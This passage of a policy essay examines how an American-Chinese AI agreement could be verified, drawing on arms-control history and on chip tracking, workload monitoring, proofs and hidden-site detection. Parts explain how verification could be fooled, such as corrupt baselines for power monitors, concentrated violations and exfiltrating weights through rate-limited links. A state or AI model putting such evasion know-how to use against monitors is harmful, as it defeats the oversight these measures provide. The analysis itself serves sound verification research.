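| 5 | 92% | 50% | 5 |
| 8 | 100% | 80% | 2 |

This partly answers both Stevenson and Zorin. Inspectors check weapons that the state is keeping, but only in part of the country. They compare what they find with the totals the state has declared, and because the state does not know which zone its rival will choose, it risks being caught if any declaration is false.

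The plan also increases inspection as arsenals shrink and hidden weapons matter more. In the earlier numerical example, inspectors needed a 28% chance of detection when cheating was worth 400 and a 67% chance when it was worth 750. If each draw of zones counts as one round, opening one zone would be enough in the first case and opening three in the second.

The percentages hold only if inspectors find every violation in an open zone. If they find only 80% of them, opening three zones gives about a 60% chance of finding a violation, not 71%. A state that cheats can also put all its violations in one zone, which cuts the chance to 30% even if the inspectors miss nothing. The method is therefore better at exposing a large, scattered violation than a single hidden data centre. Inspectors would also have to seal each chosen zone before anyone could move weapons across its border.

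Zonal inspection would still have been more dangerous for the smaller power. If a state has 20 missiles spread evenly over ten zones, opening three zones reveals six and leaves 14 hidden. A state with 1,000 missiles spread the same way would still have 700 hidden. The Soviet Union did not accept the plan, and the talks on general disarmament never produced a treaty.

### North Korea's inventory

Disarmament usually begins with a request for a complete list of a state's weapons. If the state has few weapons, handing over that list may endanger it more than handing over anything else.

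In October 2007 North Korea promised the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. It also agreed to disable its main nuclear site at Yongbyon, in return for fuel oil and steps towards removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. It delivered the declaration six months late, in June 2008, and included its plutonium production but not the number of bombs. In a separate, confidential understanding, North Korea acknowledged American suspicions about uranium enrichment and help for a reactor in Syria, without admitting that they were true.

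North Korea blew up the cooling tower at Yongbyon the next day. Before removing North Korea from the list, the United States then asked for a verification agreement that would let inspectors take samples and visit undeclared sites. North Korea objected that it had promised only a declaration at this stage, not verification. In August it stopped disabling Yongbyon and said the United States was mistaken if it thought it could search the country as it had searched Iraq.

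In October the United States took North Korea off the list after its negotiators reported an understanding on inspection, much of it unwritten. North Korea soon denied having agreed to sampling, and the six governments failed to agree on a written text in December. North Korea left the talks the following April and tested another bomb in May. In 2010 it showed American visitors a modern uranium enrichment plant, which gave the Americans good reason to think the declaration had been incomplete. The dispute over verification was the immediate cause of the breakdown and ended the work at Yongbyon, but it did not create North Korea's wish to keep its bombs.

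When talks resumed in 2018, the United States again asked for an inventory. North Korea denounced the demand as "gangster-like", and its officials reportedly said that a list of weapons and sites would be a list of targets. American officials gradually relaxed the timing of the demand, and by January 2019 their chief negotiator, Stephen Biegun, said only that a full declaration had to come at some point before disarmament was complete.

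The summit in Hanoi that February still failed. Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted most of its recent sanctions. President Trump wanted more, including sites outside Yongbyon, and gave Kim a paper that, according to Reuters, again called for a full declaration and access for inspectors. The two sides disagreed mainly over how much sanctions relief Yongbyon was worth. This was harder to settle without an inventory, because the Americans could not tell how much of the programme would be left after Yongbyon closed.

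## What an AI agreement could verify, and when

The parties to an AI agreement would be as unsure of each other's data centres as the Americans were of North Korea's nuclear sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three jobs: making sure that declared chips are used within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips that a state has hidden. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train and run most AI models.) Most of the measures in the eight published proposals they reviewed concerned declared chips, and two of the proposals had no measures for finding hidden ones.

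Inspectors would have six tasks. The methods for some tasks are much closer to ready than for others, and some tasks require the host (the state that admits the inspectors) to reveal far more.

| Task | What the host provides | What inspectors learn | What the host exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and sites | A list of sites, with types and numbers of chips | What the host admits to having | The size of its programme and a list of possible targets | Possible now |
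| Counting chips on site | Entry to the halls and serial numbers | Whether a site matches its declaration | The site's layout and security | Possible now |
| Confirming location | Timed replies from the chips | Roughly where each chip is | Little else, if the software is honest | In commercial use, but not between rivals |
| Checking what chips are used for | Power readings, network records, samples of work | Whether a site is doing forbidden training | Possibly weights, training methods and customers' data | Possible now for idle sites; pilots and laboratory tests for running ones |
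| Testing models | Weights, or supervised access to the model | Some of what the model can do | The model's abilities, or the whole model if inspectors get the weights | Possible now for models that inspectors can reach |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Electricity records and entry to suspicious buildings | Whether the declaration is complete | Military and commercial sites that may have nothing to do with AI | Good for large sites, poor for small ones |

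### Lists and serial numbers

Governments can check a declaration against outside records before anyone visits a site. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

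Records of who owns the chips do not show where they are. Epoch AI has found the buildings that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest facilities. China appears in the count mostly as a national total, so a list of its sites would give its rivals a good deal of information they may not have. At this first step, the lagging country probably reveals more than the leader, even though both declare the same kinds of information.

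Counting chips on site is old-fashioned work in which inspectors enter a hall, read serial numbers and compare them with the declaration. They do not need to see what the chips are computing, so a company can keep its weights and training methods secret from them. But they cannot tell from the visit whether the host has another hall elsewhere.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, because nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips. But some of the plants that matter are in China, and only three of the eight proposals,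 including the one by Harack and colleagues, provide for inspections at chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that each government enforces the rules at home, and they leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

### Where a chip is

A chip can show roughly where it is by responding quickly to a signal. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond cannot be more than 100 kilometres from the computer that sent the signal. Delays along the way only make the chip seem further away than it is. Signals from several computers in known places narrow down its location.

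On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), which quotes the company's announcement, reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. It combines data from the servers with measurements of communication delay and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count.

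Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which draws on Reuters, adds that Nvidia gave no start date. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. The tool could therefore show that a chip sold to Singapore has ended up in another region, but not which building it is in. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will also carry out physical checks on site.

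Nvidia built this system for export controls, and a treaty would need a different one. An American company supplies the software, an American department audits the results, and the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. China could reasonably suspect that such software reports more than location. The timing method itself would suit a treaty well, because it relies on the speed of light and reveals almost nothing about a chip's work. Both governments would need to be able to read the code and run their own timing computers.

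### Machines that are switched off

The easiest rule to check is one that requires chips to stay switched off. Inspectors can cut the power to a whole data centre from a single point and confirm that it stays off, and the host reveals almost nothing about its models. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the last resort that still works when every other check leaves doubt.

Its drawback is that data centres that train models also answer customers' questions. In a survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that the technical tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, while better tools would let the centres reopen. David, who used AI agents for much of the research, warns that he is not an expert, but his conclusion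 fits the test results below.

There are cruder limits between shutdown and normal operation. Large models are trained on many racks of chips that must constantly exchange data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with links that carry about 100 megabytes a second, making them some 4,000 times slower. A model that only has to send out text could keep working. Inspectors can see and measure the cables, and the host reveals little more than its wiring. It is uncertain how much training is possible over slow links. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that will make limits harder to enforce.

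Inspectors might also want to wipe a rack's memory periodically, so that nobody can build up a half-trained model in secret. But according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a reliable wipe has to erase more than 99.99% of the memory, some of which may be inaccessible. In one early trial, a wipe took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

### Machines that keep running

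A data centre that stays open can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips. It may be running finished models (*inference*) or training new ones, and an inspector in the hall could not tell which by sight or sound.

Measuring a chip's electricity supply is one way to tell whether it is running a model or training one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, put a coil around a GPU's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current during both kinds of work and while the chip was idle. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. In a test of continuous monitoring, it found all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

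Two problems would stop a treaty from relying on this monitor yet. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a 10,000-chip centre had that rate, there would be more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although inspectors could reduce the number by watching whole racks or waiting for repeated alarms. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work at the start. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. The method does expose very little, because no one is known to be able to extract weights or customer data from a current reading.

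A power sensor can suggest that training is going on, but the agreement may allow some training. Inspectors would then need records of what the chips were training and how much computing it took.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours, and publish the share that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20% when companies agree to slow down. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheater could defeat the basic version, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%, which is small compared with that cut. Their plan is meant for companies, and a government would have more ways to falsify a database than a company would.

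Re-running a sample of the work is a stronger check. The host records the program, input and output of every job. It keeps the record but gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string that would stop matching if anyone changed the record later. Network taps copy the traffic on the cables, giving inspectors independent evidence of what went in and out. Inspectors then pick jobs at random, and a sealed computer repeats them and reports whether the results match. In training, the host also saves snapshots of the model as it learns. The sealed computer can start from one snapshot and check that the declared data and program lead to the next, without repeating the whole run, which may have taken months.

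Suppose 1% of a centre's jobs break the rules and inspectors re-run 300 jobs at random. The chance that they miss every bad job is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% of jobs break the rules, that chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need about 3,000 re-runs to get back to 95%. These figures are correct only if the record includes everything the chips did and each re-run gives a clear answer. Two chips can produce slightly different results from the same job, so the comparison has to allow for small differences.

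The inspecting state would need the sealed computer to report accurately, and the host would need it to reveal nothing else. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system in which both sides need to trust only simple analogue components that engineers can take apart. The system duplicates everything digital on other machines and cross-checks it. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, specialists have mostly agreed on a similar minimum version, which uses devices that technicians can add to existing data centres and does not rely on either side's chips.

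The hardware exists at a small scale, on racks that hold a few dozen chips each, while a frontier data centre may hold hundreds of thousands. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects and is optimistic about them, as might be expected from a company building one of them.

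Another approach puts the monitor inside the chip, which uses a secret key to sign a statement about the program it is running. This could be cheap and quick and require few visits. But many older chips lack the necessary security features, and each side would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. That is a serious obstacle between the United States and China, though less so among allies, who might use such chips first.

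### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography may eventually replace some of this equipment. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets anyone check that a computation was correct without seeing its secret inputs. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, presents a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify that developers are keeping to limits on the pace of AI.

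*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, a published model with 400 billion parameters. On one H100, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and a checker needed about 17 seconds to verify a typical proof. Proving an answer took at least 72 times as much computing as producing it. That is too much computing for a company to prove every answer, but if inspectors demanded proofs for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, they would add about 7% to the computing needed.

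FlashProve would show which model gave an answer, but not what else the same data centre was doing or how the model was trained. The team proved mathematically that the protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the protocol, the technical paper and the running code match exactly.

Training is harder to verify. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that no technical means of verifying it exists, so current rules based on training compute depend on what companies report. They think zero-knowledge proofs could make verification possible, though other analysts judge the proofs impractical for frontier models.

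This difference affects which rule governments could enforce first. Some researchers would begin with a rule that monitored chips may only run approved models, because it is easier to verify. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that this approach could support a worldwide pause on training, but warns against putting most of the effort into it. A cap on training is harder to verify but would let some training continue. The leader's companies would presumably accept a cap more readily than a complete stop, so the rule that could be verified sooner may be harder to get them to accept.

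### Testing models

Testing needs the fewest new tools. The American and British testing offices already examine Chinese models with published weights. The best American models are closed, so Chinese officials cannot test them in the same way. An agreement could let foreign testers question a model under supervision without ever holding its weights. They would still learn what the model could do, which the leading country may consider secret in areas such as cyberattack.

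A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because the model may have abilities that the testers failed to draw out. The testers also cannot be sure that the model they examined is the one in use, though FlashProve-style proofs could confirm this. A developer could still keep a stronger model to itself, and inspectors could rule this out only by accounting for the chips needed to run it.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop where more than 100 researchers and engineers met to study how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights.

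### Data centres that nobody declared

Hidden sites are the weakest point of the scheme, as Koopmanschap and Barten conclude. Inspectors who cannot find these sites monitor only the chips that a state has chosen to show.

Analysts find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one open study, a program that detects data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

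| Size in H100-equivalents | What it looks like from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | A building with the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | A modest building with an unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
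| 100,000 | A major industrial site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

The times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. Whether satellites could detect a violation depends heavily on where governments set the limit. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could pass the 10²⁴ limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in a month. Two of the other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷. Breaking that limit within a year would take a site with about 100,000 chips, which satellites would have a good chance of detecting.

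A high limit is therefore much easier to verify, but it may not stay useful. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make the search harder.

Electricity records help in the same range. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, though that probably leaves out many Chinese ones. Inspectors could visit all of them. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much power. Cryptocurrency mining sites can also be mistaken for data centres, and the United States alone has 137 known sites, some very large.

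All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide chips. A government could not easily hide 100,000 of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000. At the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues use, 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million, which many governments could afford.

Spies and whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret data centre, because people have to build it and work in it. They are also less useful against small sites, which employ fewer people. The last resort is to demand entry to a suspicious building, which is the kind of inspection most likely to expose military sites unrelated to AI.

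### What could start now

An agreement signed today could begin with declarations, on-site counts, and tracking of new chips. It could also verify that agreed data centres were switched off, and satellites could search for other large ones. All of this is possible with existing technology. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits, software, hardware and whistleblower protection as the four routes to verification. Audits and whistleblower protection need mainly staff and laws. Location checks could follow once both governments had examined the software, perhaps within months.

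Rules about what a running data centre may do have to wait. The only one that might come early is a limit on the links between racks, if tests confirm that it slows training as much as its supporters expect. Sampled re-running has reached single racks about six years after researchers first called for AI development to be made verifiable. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the field as a small group of engineers. On 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such work, and money would help. But the equipment still has to work across a whole data centre, survive attempts to fool it, and satisfy experts in both Washington and Beijing. A reasonable guess is that this will take two or three years, and verified limits on training would probably take longer than verified inference.

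Getting China to accept verification tools will require joint work, because either side would have good reason to refuse a tool that the other designed alone. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. It cautions that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing.

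### Compared with 1946

Inspectors would start from a better position than in 1946. They would have satellites, and they would count chips with serial numbers instead of weighing uranium. New chips also pass through fewer companies than uranium ever did. Limited inspection capacity is therefore a weaker reason to refuse the first steps of an AI agreement than it was to refuse those of the Baruch Plan.

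This reason is stronger for the later steps. In 1946 only the United States had a stock of bomb material to account for, but millions of AI chips are already spread around the world. The computing needed for a given AI ability may also fall by a large factor every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb did not. The consultants' ban on dangerous national plants would have spared inspectors from judging a plant's purpose. The nearest AI equivalent is to switch the data centres off or run them jointly, and governments that want to keep using AI at home will resist both.

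Governments have handled such a gap before by leaving out what they could not check. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the 1963 test ban treaty excluded underground nuclear explosions, which needed intrusive inspection, and describes large data centres as a similarly practical place to begin with AI. Underground tests continued for decades without upsetting the balance between the superpowers, but leaving small data centres out of an AI agreement might upset it, because each improvement in algorithms would make those sites more capable.

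## Handing over chips, models and research

States have at least once given up a whole class of weapons on a timetable that set what percentage to destroy by each deadline. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which came into force on 29 April 1997, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons. Each state destroyed its own stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has never owned the weapons. The convention is therefore a better precedent for scheduling disarmament than for handing anything over to joint control.

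### Chemical weapons by percentage

Disclosure came first and was meant to be complete. Under *Article III* of the convention, a state had 30 days to declare its weapons, giving their precise locations and a detailed inventory. The OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires the coordinates of each store, a map of its bunkers, and the number and calibre of the shells that hold each chemical. After declaring a store, a state could remove weapons only to destroy them, and inspectors came promptly to count what was there. Factories had to stop production at once and close within 90 days, according to the treaty text on Lewik.

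North Korea refused to hand over a list of this kind. Russia and the United States could presumably list their chemical weapons safely, because both relied on nuclear weapons for their security. A rival who learned where the chemical weapons were could not use that information to disarm either country.

Destruction began much more slowly. States had five years to destroy most kinds of chemical weapons and equipment, but ten for weapons made with the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard agents. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal study, gives the approximate stocks that Russia and the United States declared, almost all of which were in the ten-year category.

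| Deadline | Share each state must have destroyed | Russia could still hold (tonnes) | United States could still hold (tonnes) | Difference (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 1997 | 0% | 40,000 | 28,000 | 12,000 |
| Year 3, 2000 | 1% | 39,600 | 27,700 | 11,900 |
| Year 5, 2002 | 20% | 32,000 | 22,400 | 9,600 |
| Year 7, 2004 | 45% | 22,000 | 15,400 | 6,600 |
| Year 10, 2007 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

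The convention bases this order on a principle it calls "levelling out" and on states' interest in "undiminished security" during the destruction period. The second phrase had already appeared in a negotiating report of the Conference on Disarmament (1988). Equal percentages serve both aims, because the difference between the two largest stocks shrinks at every deadline and neither state falls behind one that started with less.

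The schedule also left most of the destruction until late. A state that lost confidence in the others after five years would still have four-fifths of its weapons, and more than half of each stock was to be destroyed in the last three years. The early years were for building confidence and learning how to destroy the weapons.

### Eleven years late

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were supposed to destroy all their stocks by April 2007, but by then they had destroyed only about a quarter of what they had declared, according to SLDinfo's *The Chemical Weapons Threat Remains* (2011). The work was slow partly because the convention forbids quick methods such as dumping at sea, burial and open-pit burning, so states had to build special plants. The United States had already moved its deadline for destroying 45% of its stockpile to December 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's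 *U.S. Unable to Meet CWC 2012 Deadline*.

The convention allowed extensions of up to five years. South Korea and India finished within their extensions. At the end of 2011, four months before the last possible deadline, Russia had destroyed 60% of its stock and the United States 90%. Libya was also going to miss the deadline, after a breakdown at its disposal plant and a civil war.

The members responded mildly in the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). Late states had to submit a new plan with their own completion date, report regularly on progress and invite officials to visit their plants. The decision contained no penalties, and the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Prepares for More Libya Inspections* notes that it did not declare the late states to be in violation. Iran objected because it wanted the members to recognise non-compliance, report it to the United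 Nations and set a short time limit.

Koplow (2013), an American law professor, called the United States' delay in destroying its chemical weapons "a blatant transgression" of one of the Chemical Weapons Convention's most basic rules, and expected the delay to last at least eleven years. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023, a little over eleven years after the final deadline. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons worldwide, according to the OPCW (2023).

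Members could tolerate the delay because the remaining weapons were in declared stores that inspectors kept checking, and because a few thousand tonnes of old chemical weapons gave the United States no decisive advantage. Parties to an AI agreement could not tolerate a similar delay, because a leader that kept its most capable data centres running for an extra year might gain more than its whole present lead. The percentages covered only what states had declared. The OPCW director-general's statement announcing the end of the declared stocks also mentioned recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons.

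### Chips depend on who hosts them

Percentage-based cuts would suit chips fairly well. Suppose the United States has seven times as much compute as China and both switch off 20%, then 45%, then the rest. The United States keeps its seven-to-one lead until the last step, which should reassure Washington but may well annoy Beijing. Switching off a data centre doesn't require a special facility, so the deadlines could be much closer together than they were for chemical weapons.

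Governments can also leave chips running and move them to sites that the other side inspects. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, recommends this as part of an American-Chinese agreement called Plan A. The group is known for forecasts of rapid AI progress. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports its estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate is less hopeful, at about a million untraced chips, which would be about 5% of the world's total. Companies would still own and run the chips at the inspected sites. If the agreement collapsed, each country would keep the chips on its soil, but its rival would know where they were.

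Pooling chips in joint data centres is riskier for the leader. Suppose state A contributes 600,000 chips and state B 100,000, and they agree to house half of the pool in each country. If the agreement collapses and each government seizes the chips on its territory, both will have 350,000. B will have caught up without making any chips, regardless of who owns them under the contract. A will therefore want the pool on its own territory, and B will want at least part of it where A cannot seize it.

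### What the owner gets back

The American consultants of 1946 relied on plants and materials to keep their country ahead if the agreement failed. The large American lead in chips would similarly survive the collapse of an AI agreement. The lead of several months in models is less secure, because it also depends on weights and training methods, and China would keep any that the United States had shared.

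Shared methods also make hidden chips more useful. If a new method cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a tenth, a secret site with 1,000 chips can do what used to take 10,000. A new method could help a government with hidden chips within weeks or months, whereas in 1946 a government would have had to build a plant first.

The owner of a model can let other countries use it while keeping the weights, by answering their questions as companies do for their customers. It can stop answering if the agreement fails, though by then the other countries may have trained their own models on the answers.

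Another method is to encrypt the weights and divide the key among several governments. Forethought, a research organisation, mentions a technique for this called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In a simple version, the key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each government receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two governments can combine their points to draw the line and find the key. One government alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of governments needed to recover the key to three or ten.

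Encrypting the weights and dividing the key protects them only while they are in storage. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a host that controls the building might be able to copy them at that point. Dividing the key also doesn't help if somebody kept an unencrypted copy from before the agreement, and inspectors have no good way to prove that nobody did.

| Step | What the owner gets back if the agreement fails | What the other side keeps |
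|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off at home | All the chips, after a restart | Knowledge of where they are |
| Moving chips to inspected sites at home | All the chips | Their location and whatever inspectors learned |
| Pooling chips abroad | Only what the host returns | The chips, if it seizes them |
| Answering questions with a model | Control over future use | The answers, which can help train a rival model |
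| Encrypting weights under a divided key | Nothing unless enough key-holders agree | Nothing usable, unless somebody made a copy |
| Handing over weights | Nothing | A working model |
| Publishing training methods | Nothing | The methods, for use on any chips, including hidden ones |

Encrypting a model under a divided key also poses a risk for the leader, because if the key-holders fall out, everyone may lose the model, including the country that built it. The leader would probably accept such encryption only for models that the partners had trained together.

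### A company with weighted votes

Forethought's note has the most detailed terms for training models together. It proposes an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, after the consortium that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would own the resulting models and all the intellectual property.

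The founding members would be the United States, its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the countries essential to making advanced chips, apart from Taiwan. Taiwan, China and others could join later. Votes would be proportional to shares.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
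| All countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population | 10% |
| For sale in stages to later members and companies | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds, which the United States and the other founders would just reach with their combined 67%. Everyone else would have the remaining 33%, so even if China bought every share on sale, it could not block anything the founders agreed on.

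The other founders might have less power than these figures suggest. Companies could buy shares but would have no votes, and the 23% would go on sale gradually. If unsold and non-voting shares do not count towards the total, the United States would start with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%. It could then take even major decisions without its partners. A final treaty would need to specify whether those shares count.

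The location of the chips gives the partners more protection. Half of the organisation's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so a collapse would leave the American government with only half the chips. Forethought expects American objections, so it also suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement.

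Forethought describes the plan as a way for the United States to entrench its dominance, and expects this to appeal to Washington. The plan's main purpose is to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship with the help of AI, while keeping AGI in a single project so that nobody has to race. Forethought admits that the voting rules would under-represent most of the world's people, and says this may be the best the United States would accept. It presents the whole idea tentatively, and the note's author has become more doubtful since writing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

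The plan sets out how the leader and its allies would share a project, but it treats China as a possible late investor. It therefore leaves out the hardest part of an agreement between two rivals. According to the note, a project without China could lead to racing or conflict.

### A single laboratory

Moving all frontier research into one international laboratory would go further. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as one form their International Monopoly could take, and Forethought considers a version led by the United Nations. Forethought thinks this version would have more legitimacy than an American-led project and be more likely to include China. But it would be harder to achieve, require more concessions to authoritarian governments, and be vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council, whose veto Gromyko and Baruch argued about in 1946.

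Every scientist at a shared laboratory learns its methods and would take them home if the project collapsed. A shared atomic plant had this problem to a lesser degree. More partners also mean more people who might steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralised project prepare detailed plans for the theft of weights and for "internal power grabs", and that it keep the team that measures catastrophic risk separate from the people managing that risk. These precautions are sensible, but most would be internal. If the managers of the world's only laboratory took it over, no rival would have a comparable model to resist them with.

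### Shared rules and separate models

Plan A avoids this by leaving the models with many companies in several countries. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes two kinds of data centre. In research centres, companies would train new models side by side on large campuses, while American and Chinese auditors monitored all of them. Other centres would only run approved models for customers. The public would get access to frontier models. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre to experiment on a half-trained model, but no human could look at the weights.

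To keep the weights inside a research centre, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publishes a copy of everything that passes through. The protection depends on both measures. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. With the limit alone, a thief using the whole connection could extract it in about nine days. Because the traffic is published, however, the thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary-looking data. If only a thousandth of the traffic could carry hidden data, stealing the same model would take about 25 years.

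Plan A has no voting rules like Forethought's. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, cites a dispute in the plan's scenario over a Chinese company's progress on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, American regulators do not, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critique argues that states sign agreements largely to narrow what they will have to bargain over later, and that the United States and China are unlikely to accept any tiebreaker. One of Plan A's authors replied that muddling through with full information would still be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions.

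The same critique objects that the plan would concentrate power in governments, because monitors could read most of what people ask AI systems to do. By its account, only about one chip in a million would be available for guaranteed private use. The plan's author replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, and that the plan could work with a much larger private share.

### The case for opening the research

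Plan A's most radical proposal is "total research transparency". Companies would publish nearly all their AI research as they did it, including code, experiments and training methods, and withhold only the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items. They would therefore start sharing knowledge near the beginning of the agreement, whereas the Americans in 1946 meant to release it gradually.

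The paper's main reason is that governments will regulate AI badly if they cannot see it properly. At present, regulators who want expert advice on the newest models have to ask people at the companies they regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check those companies' claims. The paper also argues that publication would help with verification, because a forbidden training run would be harder to hide from the whole world than from a small team of overworked auditors.

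*AI 2040 Plan A* also predicts that sharing research would weaken the race. A company that had to share a dangerous new method with its competitors immediately would have less reason to spend heavily on developing it. One reader commented that this overlooks the advantage of being first. The size of that advantage probably depends on how much the method relies on things rivals cannot get quickly, such as spare chips.

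In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) supports the first argument with her own experience. She works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and had just spent months preparing a report on whether companies might lose control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a particular risk, so it could ask about known worries but could not make open requests such as "describe your training process in detail." The companies' lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss them. She writes that under full transparency, outsiders could look for themselves.

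Cotra nevertheless doubts it will happen. It would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States "to willingly give up a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. METR is trying to build such a system, so she has a professional interest in it.

### How much would leak anyway

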